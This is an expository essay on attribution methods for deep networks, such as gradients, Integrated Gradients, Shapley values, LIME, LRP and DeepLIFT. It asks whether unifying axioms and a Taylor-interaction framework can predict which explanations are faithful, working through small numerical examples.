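# Does a unified theory of attribution methods predict which explanations of deep networks are faithful?

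## What attribution methods compute and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution method scores each feature of an input for its contribution to one output of a neural network. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the entries in a patient's record. For an image, researchers usually display the scores as an overlay called a saliency map. Engineers use attributions to look for mistakes in a network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors might also want to know which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

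Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites 56 papers that each introduce an attribution method, and it does not try to be complete. Two methods applied to the same prediction often rank its features differently, so a user needs some reason to prefer one to the other, which a theory might provide. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, placed six methods in a single mathematical class, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, wrote fourteen as versions of one formula. Both groups then use the mathematics to judge which methods are sound. Whether the mathematics supports those judgments depends on what the methods compute and what "faithful" means.

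### From a network to a set of scores

A trained network takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each kind of object that a photograph might show. Attribution concerns one of those numbers at a time, such as the score for "dog", written $f(x)$. The task is to find scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to $f(x)$.

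Attribution is easy for a linear function. If $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$. Deep networks are not linear. Their most common component is the ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After a few layers of ReLUs, the effect of one feature depends on its own value and on the values of all the others. Most attribution methods are attempts to extend the linear answer to nonlinear functions like these.

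Many attribution methods need a baseline, a reference input (or set of inputs) that represents the absence of a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the idea by analogy with blame, since people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For image networks, they recommend a black image. Below, $b$ is the baseline, and $x_S$ is the input that keeps the features in the set $S$ and takes the rest from $b$.

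The simplest score is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by the linear case: near $x$, calculus supplies a linear approximation to the network, and the gradient is the list of its weights. Gradient times input,

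$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

goes one step further and recovers $w_ix_i$ exactly when the function is linear. The multiplication has an odd side effect, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out. If black pixels have the value zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

SmoothGrad itself averages the gradient over $m$ copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

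$$a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they averaged it over noisy copies of the image to smooth out these changes. Sarpong and Commey point out that, with enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of $f$. The cleaner picture therefore describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

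Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the change in each feature:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property known as completeness.

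Other methods dispense with gradients and simply take things away. Occlusion measures the fall in the output when the baseline value replaces one feature:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus\{i\}}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a grey square that they moved across photographs. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, and changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face.

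Occlusion removes a feature only from an otherwise complete input. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the feature's average effect on the output when added to every possible set of other features:

$$a_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $n$ features. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs estimate the sum. SHAP is the family of methods for doing this. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the name, replace $f(x_S)$ with the expected output given only the features in $S$.

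LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches groups of pixels or words on and off at random, records the network's output each time, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ lists which parts of it are present, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to alterations close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the scores. The alterations and weights define a neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs over which the explanation is supposed to describe the network.

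Grad-CAM applies to image networks and scores positions in a late layer, where each of several grids $A^k$ records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by its average gradient and keep the positive part of the sum:

$$a_{uv} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},$$

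with $Z$ the number of positions in a grid. The result is coarse, 14 positions by 14 in some of the networks they studied.

Finally there is modified backpropagation, which passes scores backwards through the network by rules other than the ordinary gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score $R_j$ of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

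$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_kw_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

DeepLIFT, in its simplest form, replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a ratio of differences, $\Delta h/\Delta z$, where $\Delta z$ and $\Delta h$ are the changes in the unit's input and output as the network's input goes from $b$ to $x$. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, starts from the ordinary gradient and discards part of it at each ReLU. If $r$ is the signal arriving from above and $z$ the ReLU's input, the signal that continues downwards is

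$$r' = r\cdot\mathbf{1}(z>0)\cdot\mathbf{1}(r>0).$$

The ordinary gradient contains only the first indicator. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the second comes from an earlier technique for projecting a network's internal activity back onto the image.

### A saturated function

Sundararajan and colleagues make their case against the plain gradient with a network of one feature and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1-\max(0, 1-x)$. Below $x=1$ this function equals $x$, and from there on it stays at 1. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. The gradient at 2 is 0, because the function is flat there. Integrated Gradients gives

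$$(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

since the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. This is saturation: the feature has a large effect over its whole range and none at the margin.

Gradient times input and guided backpropagation both give 0 because the ReLU is off. Occlusion, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT all give 1 because, with a single feature, each reduces to $f(2)-f(0)$. SmoothGrad's expected value is the probability that the noise pushes the input below 1, which is about 0.02 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

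Sundararajan and colleagues regard the score of 0 as an error. They require a feature to get a nonzero score when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defends the gradient, at least for smooth functions of continuous data. It defines a positive score as locally faithful only if raising the feature a little raises the output and lowering it a little lowers the output. Neither happens at $x=2$, so applying this definition to the example makes the 1 unfaithful and the 0 correct.

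Both numbers are correct for the same function $f$, but they measure different things. The 0 describes how the output responds to a small change in $x$ from 2, and the 1 is how much the output changed between $x=0$ and $x=2$. With a baseline of 1.5, Integrated Gradients also gives 0. So attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, and a theory that classified only one of the two numbers as faithful, without specifying what is being measured, would be too strong.

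### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is agreement between the scores and a stated aspect of what the network computes. The aspect has to be stated because faithfulness, as Potyka and colleagues complain, "remains a rather vague term" in the literature. For Ribeiro and colleagues, an explanation is locally faithful if it corresponds to the network's behaviour in the vicinity of the input, which in LIME means that the simple model predicts the network's outputs well across the neighbourhood. Potyka and colleagues object with an example from credit scoring. Suppose a network has learned to give a low score to everyone in a certain ethnic group, and most members of that group have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income may then predict the network's outputs accurately, and its coefficients will suggest that ethnicity plays no part. The objection is strongest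 when the neighbourhood consists of altered inputs that resemble real people, in whom the two features go together. Altering ethnicity alone would reveal that the network uses it. Even this definition of faithfulness is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

A single score may also be unable to describe a feature's effect adequately. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector whose output is the logistic function of $x^2$. As $x$ rises from −0.5 to 0 to 1, the output falls from 0.56 to 0.50 and then rises to 0.73. With −0.5 as baseline and 1 as input, Integrated Gradients gives about 0.17, which is the correct net change in output but doesn't show the fall. The gradient at any one point also gives an incomplete description, because it can't show both the fall and the rise.

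Plausibility is agreement between the scores and what a person expects to matter. People easily mistake it for faithfulness because they can look at a saliency map but not at $f$. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad largely on plausibility, by inspecting 200 images and asking whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be central to how the network decides. An explanation can have one property without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation was implausible but very likely faithful, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism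 class.

An explanation is useful if it measurably improves a person's performance on a task. This depends on the person as well as the network, so only an experiment with people can establish it. In early experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts used LIME explanations to correctly pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data. Such success does not by itself show that the scores were faithful. A map that outlines every object could help someone find objects even if it had little to do with how the network recognises them.

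### Why there is seldom a correct answer to compare with

We cannot simply grade attribution methods against correct answers, because being able to compute $f$ at any input does not settle how to divide credit when features act together. For example, let $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input and therefore limits the output. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the output stays at 0 unless both features change. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. A trained image network contains joint effects of this kind among thousands of pixels.

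The obvious substitutes for a correct answer all have defects. One can ask people to draw a box round the object and count how much of the score falls inside, but the network may also use evidence outside the box. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf under the insect, and a network may well have learned that such butterflies sit on leaves. One can delete the high-scoring pixels and see whether the output falls, but it may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the network and faults in the attribution method.

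Two tests of faithfulness recur throughout the literature. In a deletion test, experimenters remove features in order of their scores and measure how the output changes. In a randomization test, they replace the network's learned weights with random ones and check that the scores change too. Experimenters can come closer to a known correct answer by planting a feature in the data so that they know whether the network relies on it, but this gives a correct answer only about that feature.

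### Three things a theory might predict

The claim that a unified theory shows which attribution methods to trust could mean several things. The theory might predict which methods fail. For example, the gradient's formula alone shows that it will miss the contribution of a saturated feature. The theory might identify the best method overall, for any network and any user. Or it might identify the best method for a given purpose, such as one for measuring the effect of small changes and another for accounting for the difference from a baseline. A theory can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others. The saturation example supports a prediction of failure, and a recommendation once the purpose is fixed, but not an overall ranking.

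There are four competing views on whether theory can identify faithful attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee, and Deng and colleagues, hold that once many methods are written in a common form, a few reasonable requirements separate the faithful ones from the rest. Sarpong and Commey, among others, think the right method depends on the question asked, since every formula includes a choice of baseline or neighbourhood and no such choice is correct for all purposes. A third, more pessimistic view is that attributions, even from methods with sound axioms, cannot support general claims about how a network behaves. The fourth is that we should trust explanations only if they pass tests on trained networks, whatever the theory behind them.

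## The case that shared mathematics identifies the faithful methods

Correct scores are seldom available for comparison, so advocates of axioms judge the method rather than its output. They list properties that any acceptable division of credit ought to have, and prove which methods have them. Such a proof applies to every network and doesn't depend on how a network responds to unnaturally altered images. At best, the result is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only one method has all the properties, so anyone who accepts the properties must accept the method.

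### The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right,

$$g(z') = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Their six methods (LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three older ways of estimating Shapley values) all fit this form. They then require three properties. Local accuracy means that $g$ reproduces the network's output $f(x)$ when every feature is present. With $a_0=f(b)$ this is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. Missingness means that a feature already absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency compares two networks: if feature $i$ adds at least as much to the output in the second as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its score in the second must not be lower. A method without consistency could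 lower a feature's score after a change that made the network depend on it more.

According to their theorem, once someone has fixed a way of removing features, only the Shapley value has all three properties. LIME with its usual weights must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. The theorem also leads to a repair. Drop LIME's penalty on complicated models, weight each altered input by

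$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present, and the same regression returns Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, which forces $g$ to match the network exactly in those two cases.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates an older version of the theorem, which makes it clearer why only one set of scores satisfies the axioms. This version has four axioms: linearity, efficiency, dummy (a feature that never affects the output gets zero) and anonymity (renaming the features does not change their scores). Suppose a function equals 1 when every feature in some set $S$ is present and 0 otherwise. The features outside $S$ get zero by dummy. The features in $S$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by anonymity. Those scores add up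 to 1 by efficiency, so each is $1/|S|$. Apart from a constant, every function of present and absent features is a weighted sum of functions like this one, so linearity fixes its scores too.

Lundberg and Lee needed a requirement like anonymity, but left it out because they thought it redundant in their setting. Suppose a method always adds the features in the order $1, 2, \dots, n$ and credits each with the change it causes. This method has all three of their properties, yet for $f=x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) fixes this with a proof that assumes local accuracy, missingness and restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. The extra assumption is modest, since few people would want interchangeable features to get different scores, and the case for the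 Shapley value still holds.

### The uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues began with sensitivity, the requirement that the plain gradient violates in the saturation example. They added implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Training can produce different weights for the same function, and credit for the output should not depend on which weights it produced.

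DeepLIFT violates this axiom. For non-negative inputs, networks that compute $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-1)$ and $\max(0,\,\max(0,x_1-1)-x_2)$ implement the same function. As the input goes from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT gives the features 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second, because its ratios of differences depend on how the network breaks the calculation into steps. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only the function's gradients.

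The remaining three axioms are completeness, linearity and dummy. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates linearity with several models that vote, where a feature's score for the whole group should be the weighted sum of its scores for the members. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy the axioms. A path method works like Integrated Gradients but can follow any path from the baseline to the input. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

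Both steps had gaps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reviews the counterexamples and gives proofs that use further assumptions. One of these is that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Any method that satisfies this assumption, along with completeness, linearity and dummy, is an average over paths on which no feature reverses direction, at least for smooth functions. The Shapley value is also such an average, over the $n!$ paths that switch the features one at a time. To single out Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow only one path and require symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that shifting or stretching a feature's scale doesn't change the scores if the network is adjusted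 to match. Another of their theorems replaces the restriction to one path with a monotonicity condition.

So uniqueness theorems exist for both methods, and the two methods disagree.

### When two methods are the same calculation

Other theorems show that methods with quite different rationales compute the same thing, so that a fault in one is a fault in the other. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found relations of this kind. Ordinary backpropagation obtains the gradient by multiplying weights and slopes along every route through the network and adding up the routes. Some of the modified methods do the same with another number in place of each nonlinear unit's slope. If the unit receives $z$ and returns $h(z)$, that number is

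$$\underbrace{h'(z)}_{\text{gradient times input}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{h(z)}{z}}_{\text{LRP-}\epsilon}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{h(z)-h(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}}_{\text{DeepLIFT}}$$

where $\bar z$ is what the unit receives when the network is given the baseline. LRP-$\epsilon$ is the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each method finally multiplies by the feature's value or, in DeepLIFT, by its change from the baseline.

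For a ReLU, $h(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is also the ReLU's slope. LRP-$\epsilon$ is therefore identical to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, provided that $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore and biases (constants that units add to their weighted inputs) are assigned their share of the credit. For example, $f=\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 2 at $(1,1)$. Gradient times input assigns 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. LRP-$\epsilon$ divides the output into 2 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ and −1 for the bias, so the features get the same scores. If it divided the output between the features alone, they would get 1.33 and 0.67.

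Because of this equivalence, LRP-$\epsilon$ misses saturated features in ReLU networks just as gradient times input does, which is hard to guess from the usual description of relevance flowing backwards through the network. The formula also gives reason to expect problems in networks without ReLUs. A sigmoid unit returns about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so at $z=0.01$ the ratio $h(z)/z$ is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-$\epsilon$ failed to give meaningful scores in trained networks with sigmoid units, and they suspect these large ratios are the reason.

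They also proved that none of the methods on their list (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-$\epsilon$, DeepLIFT and occlusion) satisfies sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. A method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if removing any set of $n$ features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. Completeness is the special case in which the set contains all the features. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires each score to be 1, but sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to 1.

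Ancona and colleagues then measured how closely each method satisfies the property in trained image and text networks. They removed random sets of features and correlated the summed scores with the change in output. Occlusion did best for the smallest sets, as expected from its definition, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were better suited to larger ones. In a shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly, all the methods agreed, as the theorem implies. The mathematics correctly predicted equivalences and particular weaknesses, but it did not identify a best method overall, because the ranking changed with the size of the set.

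### Fourteen methods as ways of dividing a Taylor expansion

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, the published version of their 2023 preprint, make the most ambitious attempt to derive verdicts from a common form. They start with the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of products of powers. At the baseline $b$ it is

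$$f(x)=f(b)+\sum_{\kappa} I(\kappa),\qquad I(\kappa)=\frac{1}{\kappa_1!\cdots\kappa_n!}\,\frac{\partial^{\kappa_1+\cdots+\kappa_n} f(b)}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-b_i)^{\kappa_i}.$$

The list $\kappa=(\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_n)$ records the power of each feature in a term, so a term in $(x_1-b_1)^2(x_2-b_2)$ has $\kappa=(2,1)$.

Next they sort the terms. Those that contain only feature $i$ add up to its independent effect, $\psi(i)$. Those that contain exactly the features in a set $S$ of two or more add up to the interaction effect of that set, $J(S)$. Hence

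$$f(x)=f(b)+\sum_{i}\psi(i)+\sum_{|S|>1}J(S).$$

One can find $J(S)$ without any derivatives, because it equals a quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi dividend:

$$J(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(x_T).$$

The last step is to write every method as a rule for allocating these effects:

$$a_i=\sum_{j}w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_{|S|>1}w_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

The weight $w_{i,S}$ is the share of the interaction among the features in $S$ that goes to feature $i$. On this account the methods differ only in their weights. (For some of them, including Integrated Gradients, the weights vary from one Taylor term to another within the same $J(S)$.)

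Suppose that a network scores photographs for the label "study", and that its output is

$$f = 3\cdot\text{book} + 2\cdot\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book},$$

where each feature is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. All three objects are there and the baseline is an empty room. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally, so the book gets $3+\tfrac23$. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each object, because removing any one of them destroys it.

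| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The output rose by 5. As an account of that rise, occlusion has counted the interaction three times.

Deng and colleagues generalise from such cases to three principles of faithfulness. The scores should have a low approximation error, meaning they cover almost all the terms of the expansion. No part of an effect should go to a feature not involved in it. The shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect. The following table applies these principles to the fourteen methods.

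| Method | What a feature receives | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One first-order term | Low approximation error |
| LRP-$\epsilon$ | The same, in ReLU networks | Low approximation error |
| Grad-CAM | One first-order term, for a unit in a late layer | Low approximation error |
| Occlusion of single features | Its own effect and the whole of every interaction it takes part in | Complete allocation |
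| Prediction Difference | The same, averaged over several baselines | Complete allocation |
| Occlusion of patches | Every effect that involves any pixel in its patch | No unrelated features; complete allocation |
| LRP-$\alpha\beta$, which treats positive and negative contributions separately | Shares of its own interactions, and of some among features of the opposite sign | No unrelated features |
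| Deep Taylor, which keeps only the positive part of LRP-$\alpha\beta$ | The same, if its contribution is positive | No unrelated features |
| Integrated Gradients | Its own effect, and a share of each interaction term in proportion to its power | None |
| Expected Gradients | The same, averaged over several baselines | None |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | The same as Integrated Gradients, layer by layer | None |
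| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel rule) | Its own effect and a share of interactions that depends on signs, layer by layer | None |
| Shapley value | Its own effect and an equal share of each interaction | None |
| Deep SHAP | The same, layer by layer | None |

In the preprint's results, which the table follows, eight methods violate at least one principle and six satisfy all three. The web page for the published version lists seven violating methods instead of eight.

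This scheme is attractive because it gives a reason for each verdict. It predicts that occlusion scores will overstate the total when features work together, and that Deep Taylor may credit a pixel for an interaction in which it had no part. These are definite predictions of failure that users could not have made by looking at saliency maps.

### How far the principles narrow the choice

The six remaining methods disagree. Let $f=x_1^2x_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The only Taylor term is an interaction of size 1. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the powers, giving 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Both divisions are complete and neither gives anything to an unrelated feature, so we cannot use the three principles to choose between them.

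One could also require Lundberg and Lee's consistency. The functions $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same output whenever each feature is either 0 or 1, so consistency requires that they get the same scores. Integrated Gradients violates this requirement. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), it gives the two features 2/3 and 1/3 for $x_1^2x_2$, but 1/2 each for $x_1x_2$. A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the two functions differ everywhere in between, and that the scores from a method for continuous inputs ought to reflect this. Consistency makes everything between the baseline and the input irrelevant, and in this respect the axiom is close to the conclusion that Lundberg and Lee want to draw from it.

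Deng and colleagues say that a method that satisfies all three of their principles may not be ideal, and that suitability depends on the task. For classifying images, they think the Shapley value may be the better choice, because Integrated Gradients tends to give larger attributions to pixels with larger values, such as white ones.

The baseline is a second thing that the principles leave open. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives Shapley scores of 1/2 and 1/2. Move the baseline to $(1,0)$ and they become 0 and 1, since only $x_2$ now changes. The interaction has vanished too, because the expansion at the new baseline attributes the whole rise to $x_2$ alone. Whether an effect counts as independent or as an interaction is therefore not a fact about the network by itself, and each baseline has its own complete allocation. (How to choose baselines and paths in practice is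 a separate matter.)

Another difficulty is that the fourteen formulas share a form but do not all divide up the same quantities. The proof for gradient times input expands the function at the input, whereas the proofs for occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value expand it at the baseline. In the study's example, gradient times input and occlusion both give scores of 5, 2 and 2. Yet under the theory, occlusion is wrong because it counts the interaction too often, and gradient times input is wrong because it leaves terms out. Both methods do misstate the total, but the explanation of the error depends on which expansion is used.

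Taylor expansions suit smooth functions, and ReLU networks are not smooth. In the saturation example, the expansion at the baseline 0 is $x$, which predicts an output of 2 at the input, where the true output is 1. This problem affects the division by powers in Integrated Gradients, but not the Harsanyi dividend, which needs only outputs. For DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP, LRP-$\alpha\beta$ and Deep Taylor, the proofs cover only how scores pass through one layer, and a method can behave well in every layer and still go wrong over the whole network. DeepLIFT satisfies all three principles in the table but violates implementation invariance, and Ancona and colleagues show that it does not even satisfy completeness in networks that multiply signals together.

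### The many Shapley values

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the Shapley axioms do not pick out one method, even if we accept them fully. The axioms apply to a function that assigns a value to each set of features, and a network defines such a function only once someone decides how it should handle absent features. People have made that decision in several ways and obtained very different scores, which the paper argues makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

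A small example shows how large the difference is. Suppose the network returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The input is $(1,1)$.

| Source of values for absent features | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline, $(0,0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| The data, ignoring the features that are present | 0.5 | 0 |
| The data, given the features that are present | 0.25 | 0.25 |

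Each row gives the unique Shapley solution for one way of treating absent features. In the last row, the second feature gets half the credit although the network never uses it, the kind of counterintuitive result that Sundararajan and Najmi describe. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the rule in the last row. To make the calculation manageable, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which yields the rule in the row above. Sarpong and Commey note that these two rules agree only if the features are mutually independent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another version, which draws the absent features from a causal model of what would happen if someone set the present features to their values.

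The best reply is to accept the point and finish specifying the problem, as Sundararajan and Najmi do with Baseline Shapley, a method for which they prove a new uniqueness theorem. They are thus criticizing careless appeals to the axioms, and they still use axioms to compare methods. One can also defend the 0.25. A person who learns only that $x_2=1$ can infer that the output is 1, so $x_2$ carries information about the output even though changing it would have no effect. Someone who wants to know what the network uses should reject that score, while someone who wants to know what the features reveal may accept it, and the axioms don't determine which purpose applies.

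Shapley scores also depend on how the model's output is expressed. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, computed them for the same statistical model with its output expressed as a probability, as log-odds and as a yes-or-no decision. The three sets of scores could differ in a feature's sign and in which feature mattered most. This contradicts no theorem, since the three outputs are different functions, but a user who asks for "the" explanation of a prediction may not realise that it depends on which output was chosen.

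### Whether the axioms suit the purpose

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a broader objection, on both mathematical and human grounds. It argues that the Shapley value introduces properties we may not expect of an explanation, and that the results do not match what people want explanations for. Even a perfect method for dividing a payoff among players may not explain a prediction, because the two problems are different.

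The requirement that scores be additive illustrates the worry. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both assign scores of 1/2 and 1/2 to $x_1x_2$ and to $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Removing either feature reduces the first function's output to zero but only halves the second's, so a reader can't determine from the scores what removing $x_1$ would do. A defender can fairly answer that every summary loses something and that these scores were only meant to show where the total came from. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* also allows for narrow settings in which the scores have a clear interpretation. But a defender who gives this answer gives up the claim that the axioms capture faithfulness in general.

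*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and proves that, for functions of true-or-false features, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The paper calls a feature relevant if it appears in some set of feature values that guarantees the output and would no longer do so if any value were dropped. Take "$x_1$ or $x_2$" with $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false. The value of $x_1$ guarantees the output alone, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If absent features are equally likely to be true or false, $x_1$ gets 3/8 and $x_2$ gets −1/8. These Shapley values are calculated correctly, and $x_2$ gets a nonzero value because learning that it is false lowers the expected output for someone who doesn't yet know $x_1$. The proof shows that a high Shapley value is no sign of relevance in the paper's sense, but "refutation" is too strong a word unless one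 already agrees that importance means guaranteeing the output.

A later theorem about complete and linear methods raises a different doubt, about whether any of these scores support general claims about a network.

### What Deng and colleagues tested

Deng and colleagues derived their verdicts on the fourteen methods by proof. They then compared those verdicts with measurements on trained networks, but the comparison is weaker support than it may seem.

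One set of experiments checked the algebra by comparing the scores that the theory implies for seven of the methods with the scores those methods actually produce, using polynomials and small networks trained on handwritten digits. The average discrepancy was at most 2.69%, but a method's scores can be unfaithful even when the formula for them is correct. The experiments used sigmoid networks to avoid the breaks in a ReLU's gradient, kept only first- and second-order terms, and obtained each baseline by adding random noise to the input. A low-order expansion is most accurate near the point of expansion, so the small errors do not show that it would work as well from a distant baseline such as a black image.

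In experiments on small sigmoid networks, methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity, which is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes after part of the input is removed. This is evidence for the ranking, but the measure is not independent of the principles, because a method that counts interactions several times will tend to overstate the change when several of the interacting features are removed together. On two larger image networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, the same methods were also "a bit better on average" at placing their highest scores inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

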